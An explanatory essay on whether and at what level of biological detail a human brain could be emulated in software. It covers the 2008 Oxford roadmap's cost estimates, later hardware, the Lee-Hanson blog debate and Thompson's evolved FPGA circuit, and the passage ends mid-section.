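# Level of detail in brain emulation: what follows if the brain has no separable program

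## Why computers are easy to emulate and brains are not

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would map an individual brain in fine detail and turn the map into software that behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a roadmap for it. A model can treat each nerve cell as a single unit, follow the currents inside it or track its molecules, and the computing power required rises steeply as the detail increases. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine routinely imitates another with little extra computing power. Whether the same is possible for brains depends on what makes it possible for computers.

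The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s games console, is a simple case. Its processor has a few registers, each holding a small number, and its memory holds the game as a long list of numbers. An emulator on a modern PC stores the same registers and memory as ordinary variables and runs a loop. Fayzullin's *How To Write a Computer Emulator* describes a loop that reads the next number from memory, moves a pointer along by one, and jumps to a few lines of code that do what the real chip would do for that number, such as adding one register to another. The loop also counts the clock cycles the chip would have taken, so that it can refresh the screen at the right moments, but it doesn't simulate the chip's voltages.

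A digital computer can be emulated without copying every detail because it follows a specification, written by its designers, that settles which aspects an emulator must copy and which it may ignore, as Timothy B. Lee points out in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. For a processor, the core of that specification is the instruction set, the list of available operations and what each one does. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) places the boundary between software and hardware at the instruction set. Two chips that differ inside can still run the same program if they implement the same instruction set.

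A few hobbyists have built emulators without this shortcut, so we can estimate how much computation it saves. Killian (2022), in *MetalNES Is The Ultimate NES Emulator*, describes two NES emulators written by the programmer Icer Addis. NESticle ran most of the console's games well on a 486, an early-1990s PC. MetalNES, which simulates the console transistor by transistor, takes minutes to draw one frame. A later transistor-level project, AprVisual, needs about 10 seconds a frame on a desktop processor, some 600 times slower than the console. Even these transistor-level programs treat each transistor as a switch, and simulating its electrons would take far more computation.

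The line between what matters and what does not is a little less clear than Lee's account implies. A console's chips work in parallel, and a game may depend on the graphics chip reading memory while the processor is halfway through an instruction. The developer of another emulator, mGBA (2017), explains that getting every such event onto the correct clock tick is slow, and that what happens within an instruction is often poorly documented. mGBA's Game Boy Advance emulation runs each instruction whole and counts the right number of ticks for it, which usually gives the same result. Emulators of newer consoles go further and replace entire components with code that has the same visible effect. So emulator writers choose a level of detail too, and sometimes discover by trial what a game depends on, but nearly all of their choices lie above the level of voltages.

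### How thresholds separate logic from physics

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones explains that engineers can simulate a mobile phone's processor before the factory has made one, because the chip can be described at three levels. At the bottom are electrons and ions, whose behaviour gives the semiconductors their electrical properties. Above them are circuit elements such as transistors, for which an engineer needs little more than a curve relating current to voltage. At the top are logical operations on 0s and 1s. Many different arrangements of atoms give the same logic, so the simulation works even though no two chips are alike atom for atom and a quantum-mechanical calculation of the whole device is hopeless.

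Thresholds make a computer's logic separable from its circuits. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) first describe a circuit without thresholds. A voltage between 0 and 1 represents the brightness of a point in a picture and passes through a chain of blocks, each meant to copy its input. Each block introduces a small error, so an input of V comes out as V + ε. Later blocks can't detect the error because V + ε is also a valid brightness. The errors accumulate, so longer chains produce worse images.

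In a digital circuit, any voltage below a lower limit counts as 0 and any voltage above an upper limit counts as 1. The range between them is a forbidden zone, where the designer guarantees nothing. Outputs must meet stricter limits than inputs. Suppose an input below 0.3 volts counts as 0, but a gate that outputs a 0 must send less than 0.2 volts. If noise raises that output to 0.27 volts, it still counts as 0 at the next gate, whose own output meets the stricter limits, so the noise goes no further. Anyone can therefore work out what a very large circuit will do from tables of 0s and 1s alone.

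According to the notes, the world is not inherently digital, and engineers have to make it behave digitally. No engineer did this for the brain, and Jones sees no reason to expect a clean digital layer in an organ that evolved. Jones adds that in brains, processing information keeps rebuilding the machinery that does the processing.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

That machinery consists largely of neurons, the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends them along another fibre, the axon. Ion channels, proteins that open and close pores in the neuron's outer membrane, change the voltage across the membrane by letting charged atoms through. When this voltage rises far enough, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike triggers the release of chemicals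 that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, which helps to store memories. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. Jones gives the human brain about 100 billion neurons and between a hundred and a thousand trillion synapses.

A spike resembles a digital signal in that it either happens or does not. But the timing of spikes and the strength of synapses vary continuously, and synapses release chemicals partly at random.

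Researchers measure the computation a brain model needs in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, using models that treat the cell as a single point or divide it into five segments. It estimates about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole mouse brain. A single current graphics chip is fast enough for that but has too little memory to hold the model.

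### Emulation, simulation and scale separation

An emulation is a model that reproduces a system's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail. A simulation is any model that reproduces some of a system's properties, so emulations are one kind of simulation. Fayzullin illustrates the difference with Pac-Man. A program that imitates the arcade machine's hardware and runs the original game code on it is an emulator, whereas a new game with similar graphics only simulates the old one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It may capture the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

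Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition rules out chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow without limit. Even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the brain might have taken.

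The definition does not specify what x includes. It could be the position of every atom or the firing rate of every brain region. A coarse choice works only if the system has scale separation, meaning that one can predict its large-scale behaviour without tracking its smaller parts individually.

A laser has this property. Inside it, enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet physicists can predict how its modes (the patterns of light it sustains) grow and decay from equations for the modes alone. Hillerbrand (2015), in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction*, chose the laser as a case study because it is far from equilibrium, as living things are, and still allows quantitative forecasts. Turbulence lacks this property because large eddies feed smaller ones, with no gap in size where a modeller could separate the two. Sandberg and Bostrom use it as their example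 of a system whose large-scale course nobody can predict without also simulating the small scale.

### From a missing program to a high cost

The argument that brain emulation must be expensive runs as follows:

1. A brain has no program separate from the tissue that runs it.
2. A modeller therefore has no specification, and so no list of details that are safe to drop.
3. Without that list, the modeller descends to a level whose rules science already knows, such as the electrical behaviour of membranes or the chemistry of proteins.
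4. Lower levels have more parts and faster events, so the cost rises.

Descending in this way can succeed. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of the processor from an old Atari console. A group called Visual6502 had built the simulation from the physical chip by removing the casing, photographing the silicon and tracing the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. It could run Donkey Kong, although the animated version that the group released in 2010, which ran in a web browser, was a million times slower than the real chip, according to NESdev Wiki's *6502*. Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated processor and failed to recover the organisation that engineers know it has. Making a working copy therefore did not require understanding the whole chip, only knowing its wiring and exactly what a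 transistor does. That is much easier than knowing what a neuron does, because the chip has one type of transistor, which behaves deterministically, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, all of them noisy.

A brain with no program to extract could still have a level above which finer detail averages out. A laser, for example, runs no program, but its modes are predictable without modeling its individual atoms. Writers on the subject often conflate the lack of a program with the lack of such a level when they explain why emulation must descend to finer detail.

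An article from Research in Estonia (2026) contrasts computing in layers of software on hardware with computing spread across many coupled levels, as if a system had to be one or the other. Jones concludes from the missing digital layer that a true simulation must work at the scale of molecules. He also argues that ion channels, synapses and learning all rely on proteins that change shape. This shows that the brain depends on molecules, but not that a model must track each one. A laser depends on its atoms too, and it can be modelled without tracking them individually.

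The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru defend the stronger claim that the scales are inseparable. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises their view, everything from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms is so tightly coupled that a change at one scale changes the computation as a whole. Coupling alone does not make scales inseparable, since the atoms and the light in a laser are also coupled. The scales are separable if a few averaged quantities can stand in for the small parts. Showing that a small part matters is not enough either. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. That is a reason to keep individual neurons in the model, but little evidence that it must include the molecules inside them. Similarly, when Jonas and Kording removed the Atari chip's transistors one at a time, they found 1,560 without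 which none of their three games would run, yet nobody has to simulate the electrons in those transistors.

How far apart the two claims are depends on the meaning of "program". Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a broad one. Let X be the fine-grained state of a system and Z a coarse description of it. Z is self-contained if the past of X is no better a guide to the future of Z than the past of Z is:

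p(future of Z | past of X) = p(future of Z | past of Z)

When a computer executes c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b, and knowing the spins of the electrons in its transistors would not help predict it. Rosas and colleagues explore what follows if anything self-contained in this way, under interventions as well as for predictions, counts as software. By that standard, the modes of a laser would be software, and a brain without software would also lack scale separation. In the everyday sense, a program can also be copied onto another machine, so a system can lack a program and still have scale separation. An example is what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* discusses. A device learns settings that work only on that one piece of hardware, and the computation dies with it. An engineer could presumably still model such a device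 by its voltages and leave out its electrons.

If the brain merely lacks a program, emulating it takes as much computation as simulating the coarsest level at which finer detail averages out. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at least one such level exists between atoms and the whole brain. They mention the synapse as a candidate, where a simple rule for its effects would replace its chemistry. They concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no such level existed.

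Cost estimates can also be high because modellers include details without knowing whether behaviour depends on them. Visual6502 simulated 3,510 transistors, but a programmer with the processor's manual can run Donkey Kong without simulating any of them. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first brain emulations may likewise need finer detail than later ones, because their builders will not have had the experience to tell which elements are necessary. Part of the computing cost of a first emulation would then come from not knowing what to leave out, and that part could fall even if computers did not improve. Zanichelli and colleagues count the role of glia (brain cells other than neurons), of direct electrical links between neurons and of many signalling chemicals among the open questions. They regard the matter as purely empirical and propose to settle it first in roundworms, larval zebrafish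 and fruit flies, by recording the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual animals and finding out which details a faithful model needs.

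## The 2008 Oxford roadmap: levels of detail and what each costs

Sandberg and Bostrom treat the brain's missing specification as a problem that enough data and computing power can overcome. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what an emulation would require. Its main hypothesis is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces memory or thought. They would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

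Sandberg and Bostrom give rhythmic brain activity as an example. Suppose neurons firing in step help the brain combine separate features into one concept. A modeller who had never heard of this theory would still reproduce the rhythms by simulating the neurons and their connections accurately, because the rhythms arise from them.

The hypothesis still requires some understanding of the brain. Modellers have to know enough about the brain to decide which data to collect, and enough about its behaviour to notice when a model goes wrong. They also have to know how the parts work, which Sandberg and Bostrom list as a separate assumption. The copy of the Atari chip ran because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. For a brain, what modellers need to know depends on what they treat as a part.

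### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, adapting a scale by workshop participant John Fiala. The table gives their estimates for running a human brain in real time. Each level from 5 to 11 includes everything in the level before it and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | Operations per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s as printed |
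|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole mental functions, as in classic AI | 100 to 1,000? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 10^5 regions, 10^7 links | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels along each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
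| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | about 10^26 atoms | ? | 10^13 to 10^20 | ? |

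Level 4 uses point neurons, model cells with no shape that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Level 5 uses compartment models, which divide each neuron into many short segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels.

A modeller needs less understanding and more computation at each step down the table. At level 10, physicists already know the rules well, since they are those of basic mechanics, but the modeller has to track 10^25 molecules. At level 1, a few hundred modules might be enough, but somebody would have to work out what each of them does. A molecular model also needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as the type and position of each molecule, while a model of mental functions needs far fewer but very complicated ones.

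Better understanding can also reduce the computation needed. The standard equations for a spike, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describe the flow of charged atoms through the membrane. In 2004, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich counted about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of one neuron with these equations. He had analysed them and derived a two-variable model that takes only 13 operations and still reproduces most of the firing patterns of real neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulations might use such shortcuts, provided the discarded detail does not affect anything the rest of the network depends on, such as the exact timing of spikes.

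### Where the cost comes from

The costs in the table are mechanistic estimates, meaning that they come from counting the brain's parts and the cost of modelling each one:

FLOP/s = entities × operations per entity per step × steps per second

For four of the levels this gives:

- Level 4: 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19
- Level 5: 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22
- Level 6: 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25
- Level 10: 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 = 10^43

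The printed figure for level 4 is 10^18, a tenth of what its inputs imply. Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates debatable and say that a tenfold error shifts their predicted dates by only about five years. With the corrected figure of 10^19, moving from level 3 to level 4 multiplies the computation required by 10,000. A factor of 100 comes from tracking the synapses of individual neurons, with 10^11 neurons and 10^4 synapses per neuron. More operations and shorter time steps each contribute another factor of ten. The steps must be about a millisecond long because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two spikes came first, even when the spikes are less than 5 milliseconds apart.

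At level 5 the number of entities stays the same, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume about one compartment per synapse. The operations rise a hundredfold to cover the ion channels. The time steps rise tenfold because a channel can open in 0.1 milliseconds.

The figure for this level, 10^22 FLOP/s, is uncertain. The table lists 10^3 operations per millisecond, in line with Izhikevich's 1,200, which would make the total 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed 10^22 is right only if every 0.1-millisecond step takes 10^3 operations. The table also lists ten variables per compartment, and counting each variable as an entity would give 10^23. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10^18 for the same kind of model with the same number of compartments, because it lists the 1,200 operations as per second instead of per millisecond.

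The thousandfold increase in computation at level 6 comes entirely from the number of entities, since the model has ten times as many compartments and follows 100 substances in each. Levels 7 and 8 each multiply the entities by ten again, and level 9 does the same while also taking time steps a hundred times shorter. From level 9 to level 10, the computation required rises by a factor of 10^13. The larger number of molecules accounts for a factor of 10^4, and the other 10^9 comes from shortening the time step from a microsecond to a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.

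Several of these figures assume that a program updates every quantity as often as the fastest-changing one. At level 7 that means recalculating 10^19 quantities 10,000 times a second, although gene activity changes over minutes to hours. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a model could take longer time steps for gene activity, so such a program might run level 7 with much less than 10^26 FLOP/s.

### Which level would be enough

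In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, and that mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. By the roadmap's figures, a first emulation would then need between 10^5 and 10^12 times as much computation as a mature one. The poll is weak evidence about the brain, because the roadmap names only 13 participants and their answers weren't based on experiments.

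Fiala argued that level 4 was the likely minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another. He thought level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that contributes to the brain's computation, including ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells, the adaptation of proteins and the randomness of synapses. Other participants thought that even an individual's particular traits would need at least level 5.

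The answer also depends on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom's least demanding standard for a working emulation is activity typical of the species, such as the slow brain waves of deep sleep. A stricter standard is the full range of human behaviour and learning. An even stricter one is a copy of one individual, with brain activity closer to the original's than to any other brain's, and with most of the original's memories and skills. A pet's owner should be able to recognise the pet's emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also list consciousness and personal identity as possible standards, but leave them aside.

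A model that passes an easy test may be too coarse for a harder one. A model with fixed synapses might produce the waves of deep sleep, but it could not learn. Sandberg and Bostrom compare such a mind to that of a confused patient who cannot form new memories. In a real brain, lasting changes to synapses require changes in gene activity, which the scale includes only at level 7 and finer levels. In 2008, nobody knew whether a simpler rule could replace these changes in a model. Similarly, a level 2 model uses a wiring plan common to the whole species, so it cannot represent a particular person.

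However, if people's brains differ mainly in the strengths of their synapses, a level 4 model of a particular person takes only as much computation to run as one with typical strengths. The extra work is in scanning the brain and inferring those strengths from the images. Sandberg and Bostrom call this inference the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan.

All these judgements assume scale separation, meaning that there is a cut-off below which finer details need not be modelled. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the cut-off might lie at the synapse, at the scale where concentrations can replace individual molecules or, less probably, at minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex. It might also lie as far down as atoms. Without a cut-off, emulation would be infeasible because the details left out of any model would keep affecting the brain's behaviour.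 Researchers could still build useful simulations of particular processes, but none would reproduce the causal workings of the whole brain.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue that no system has a single correct level of description. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, and they assume it is feasible. A modeller can merge a neuron's thousands of compartments into fewer, but the error grows gradually, and there is no accepted rule for how many are enough. Halving the time step usually doubles the computation. They would therefore test an emulated person on a wide range of skills and look for the model that scores best within a given budget.

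The roadmap also cites genetic evidence that small molecular differences matter. For example, the COMT gene codes for a protein that breaks down the signalling chemical dopamine at the front of the brain, and researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory. This is a good reason to include dopamine in a model, but a weaker reason to simulate the protein, since a single number for how fast dopamine disappears might have the same effect.

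### Treating the level as a random number

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) drew the required level of detail at random because it is unknown. He ran 100,000 simulations. Each one picked a level from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a variance of one level, and looked up the computation that level would take. It then picked a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for the future growth of computing power per dollar, which eventually flattened out. It also drew random dates for adequate brain scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

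In the futures where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In 20% of all the futures, hardware never became good enough. Where emulation arrived, computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If emulation required roughly the detail of level 7 or finer, it was unlikely ever to become feasible.

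The dates depend heavily on how fast computing is assumed to grow. With another set of historical data, the median moved to 2059, but 51% of the model's futures never had enough hardware. When growth followed the slower long-term trend without flattening, the median was 2115. Sandberg describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses. The guess about the level came from the workshop's consensus, an informal poll that the model turned into a bell curve of probabilities. The curve gave almost no weight to level 10 and none to the possibility that no level is sufficient.

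### Hardware since 2008

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", explaining that nobody yet knew how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They quoted the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which leaves out level 10. Computers had become far faster since 2008, but the range of estimates had not narrowed. The paper's highest storage estimate, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, repeats an error in the roadmap, whose own inputs of 10^15 compartments at 14 bytes each give 1.12 × 10^17 bits.

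As reference points, they estimate the hardware needed to run two fairly simple models. One uses point neurons. The other uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in neurons with five compartments, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They find that either model of a roundworm or fruit fly brain could run on a single modern graphics chip, while a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of chips. A human brain would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 chips with a combined theoretical peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s.

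This is far below the roadmap's figure for level 5 because the roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. With five compartments per neuron and 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, 10^11 neurons need 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than the roadmap's figure for level 4. Models at the same level can therefore differ by a factor of thousands in the computation they need. Most of the remaining computation is for synapses. A program that performs ten operations on each of 10^15 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds needs 10^20 FLOP/s.

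An event-driven program avoids much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If every neuron fired once a second, the synapses would need 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^20, with no loss of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a smaller reduction of a few orders of magnitude. In large, busy networks, tracking the spikes requires computation that offsets part of the reduction.

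Neither reference model includes the lasting changes to synapses that store new memories, so neither would meet the roadmap's standard of human learning. Both also leave out glia and the chemicals that adjust the activity of groups of neurons. These estimates therefore show that today's machines have the raw speed to run a simple model of a human brain, but that may not be enough for an emulation.

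Memory has turned out to be a bigger obstacle than expected. Sandberg assumed in 2014 that computers would have enough storage for any given level many years before they had enough processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the links between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammal brains. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory. Its speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s exceeds the printed requirement for level 4, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for that level.

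Sandberg and Bostrom also worked out when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. If supercomputers kept improving at their recent pace, the dates were 2019 for level 4, 2033 for level 5 and 2111 for level 10. The slower trend for ordinary computers gave 2042, 2068 and 2201. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the fastest machine on the November 2026 list reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about twice the printed requirement for level 4 and a fifth of the corrected one. Leading supercomputers typically cost about $600 million, so the forecast of 2019 for level 4 was much too early.

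Part of the error was in the starting point. The supercomputer dates begin in 2008 with Roadrunner, an American machine that ran at about 10^15 FLOP/s but cost around $100 million, a hundred times the stated budget. Speed also rose more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. They expected it to rise tenfold every 3.7 years, which would have produced a machine of about 10^20 FLOP/s by now, but from Roadrunner to LineShine it rose tenfold every five and a half years on average.

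The largest AI data centres have much higher peak speeds than the machines on that list. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, name Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole Colossus campus in Memphis has 670,000 AI chips. If each is only as fast as the chips in the first cluster, the campus could reach about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. These peak figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, while the supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. The lower precision may not matter much, because some neural models use 8 bits or fewer, according to Linssen and Koene.

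The campus thus has about 70 times the speed needed for level 4, according to the corrected arithmetic. For level 5, it has about two thirds of the required speed if the roadmap's table means that a compartment takes 10^3 operations per millisecond, but only 7% if it means 10^3 operations per time step. Level 6 would need some 15,000 such campuses. Heffernan puts the capital cost of the existing one at $48.7 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected a $1 billion project, which they likened to the Manhattan Project, to be able to achieve level 5 in 2022 based on the trend for supercomputers, or in 2049 based on the trend for ordinary computers.

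## Lee against Hanson: must an evolved system be simulated in full detail?

The roadmap's costs matter only if one of its affordable levels is detailed enough to emulate a brain. In January 2011 the technology writer Timothy B. Lee and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether any of those levels could be detailed enough. Hanson had predicted on the podcast EconTalk that within a few decades people would scan human brains and "port" them to computers, so that an extra copy of a person would cost no more than a new machine. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee replied that there was no reason to think this would ever be possible.

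Lee argued that a computer can be emulated exactly because it has a specification. The brain has none, so anyone who simulates it has to guess which details matter, and Lee held that such guesses always leave out something that affects the behaviour of the whole. Even good models of nerve cells are simplifications, and he expected their small errors to grow across a whole brain, as small errors in a weather model ruin a long-range forecast. He added that decades of faster computers had improved weather forecasts only modestly.

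### Hanson's decoupling argument

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson answered that brains do have a designer of a kind, because natural selection has shaped them over millions of years to process signals. A signal processor maintains an intended relation between particular inputs and outputs. Like any physical object, it also has a vast number of other properties that can vary, such as its temperature and the positions of its atoms. If these disturbed the signals, the relation would break down, so a working signal processor must keep its signals largely separate from its other properties. Hanson calls this decoupling.

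One can write the claim as an equation. Split the state of the brain into the signals, s, and all the rest, r. In general the next signals depend on both, and on the inputs I:

s(t+1) = f(I, s(t), r(t))

Hanson's claim is that r has so little effect that a much simpler rule h will do:

s(t+1) ≈ h(I, s(t))

A modeller then needs only s and h. Hanson allows one exception, for processors that deliberately use a source of randomness. He rejects Lee's comparison with the weather because the weather has no intended outputs, so nothing has made it decouple.

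Hanson cited artificial ears and the brain's resilience as evidence. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the hearing nerve through electrodes, without modelling the tissue of the inner ear. Hanson put the number of users at 200,000 and expected artificial eyes to follow soon. He conceded that someone with one natural and one artificial ear could tell them apart, but said the artificial one serves most of the same practical purposes. He also pointed out that people still function after a knock on the head, or with a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal.

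Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objected that nobody makes an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they built a device that performs the ear's function in a very different way. Lee argued that nobody could do this for the brain, because nobody had a detailed account of its functions. He also complained that Hanson had changed his position. On the podcast, Hanson had said that scanning a brain would make understanding it unnecessary, but now he said that someone had to identify its key signals first.

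Lee is right about the ear. A cochlear implant shows that engineers can replace a part whose function they know, which is little help to someone who has a brain scan but doesn't know what the scanned parts do. An implant also sends its signal to a living brain, which can learn to interpret it. In a complete emulation, every part would be an approximation, and no original tissue would remain to compensate for the errors.

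The complaint about a changed position is weaker. In a note added to his post the same evening, Hanson said that emulation needs decent models of how each type of cell processes signals, but no further understanding of how the brain works. This is close to the roadmap's hypothesis that modellers need to understand the brain's parts but not the whole. Hanson thought good models of some cell types already existed and scientists only had to produce them for the others.

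The brain's tolerance of drugs is better evidence than the ear, since it concerns the brain itself. A drug can alter the chemistry of a huge number of synapses at once, and if a person can still do most jobs on it, that work cannot depend on every synapse being exactly right. But a moderate dose wears off, whereas a model's errors would act in the same direction for as long as it ran and could slowly distort what it learned. Anaesthetics disable the brain chemically, so a model can't leave the chemistry out altogether. At most, tolerance of drugs suggests that modelling the chemistry's average effect could be enough.

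Hanson later used the same reasoning against Jones, who treats the molecule as the basic unit of the brain's computation. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson says that Jones's argument would apply equally to bones, muscles and lungs, yet engineers have built working replacements for many organs without modelling their molecules. He thinks evolution uses abstraction and modular parts much as engineers do. Bodies, for example, have one main type of muscle for many movements, one blood system that carries almost everything, and one main system for fast signals. He adds that randomness is no obstacle because a computer can imitate it easily. He still expects a brain scan to need fine spatial detail and a good deal of chemical detail.

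The example of replaceable organs has the same weakness as the example of the ear, because engineers knew what each organ had to do. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, added that modules in biology are looser than in engineering. A single part often serves several functions, and a function is often shared among several parts.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Jones had pointed out that the brain keeps rebuilding its own circuits, and Hanson replied that chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) can do this too. An FPGA is a grid of small cells, and software can set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. Another reader pointed to a counterexample that also used an FPGA. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson 1997) describes a signal processor, produced by artificial selection, that did not decouple from the chip's other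 physical details.

Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and had no clock. These limits made the task hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, respectively.

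A string of 1,800 bits set the cells and their connections. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each string into the real chip, fed the chip the tones, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favoring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible error. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

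Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to the result. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The circuit relied on the cells' continuously varying voltages, which digital designs normally do not use, instead of treating the cells as logic gates. Neither a later digital simulation, which included signal delays and stray capacitance, nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

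Hanson's "must" is therefore too strong. Thompson selected for a clean relation between input and output and got one, but inside the circuit r mattered as much as s. Even someone with the chip's manual and a complete list of its settings could not have predicted what it did, and a brain scan would provide less information than that.

The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but outside it the dividing line between the two tones shifted. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, review a follow-up in which Thompson evolved the circuits further on five chips, held at extremes of temperature,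 supply voltage and other conditions. In four out of five cases the circuits became more robust.

So how far an evolved processor decouples depends on how much its conditions varied during selection. This favours Hanson to some extent, because conditions for brains vary widely. Every person grows a new brain from slightly different cells, and it has to keep working through fever and hunger while its proteins wear out and are replaced. But selection protects a brain only against things that vary. If some property of ion channels is the same in every healthy human, the brain may depend on it completely, and a modeller could not infer from the brain's general toughness that the property is safe to leave out.

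### Three conditions on brain software

McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, gives reasons to expect the brain to be more like Thompson's circuit than a computer. Computers keep software separate from hardware so the same program can run on different machines. A brain runs only one mind, so evolution had no reason to separate the two. Separation would also waste energy. McLean notes that neuromorphic chips, which tie computation closely to the hardware, can be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors. Finally, natural selection adds new functions by altering what already exists instead of building clean new modules.

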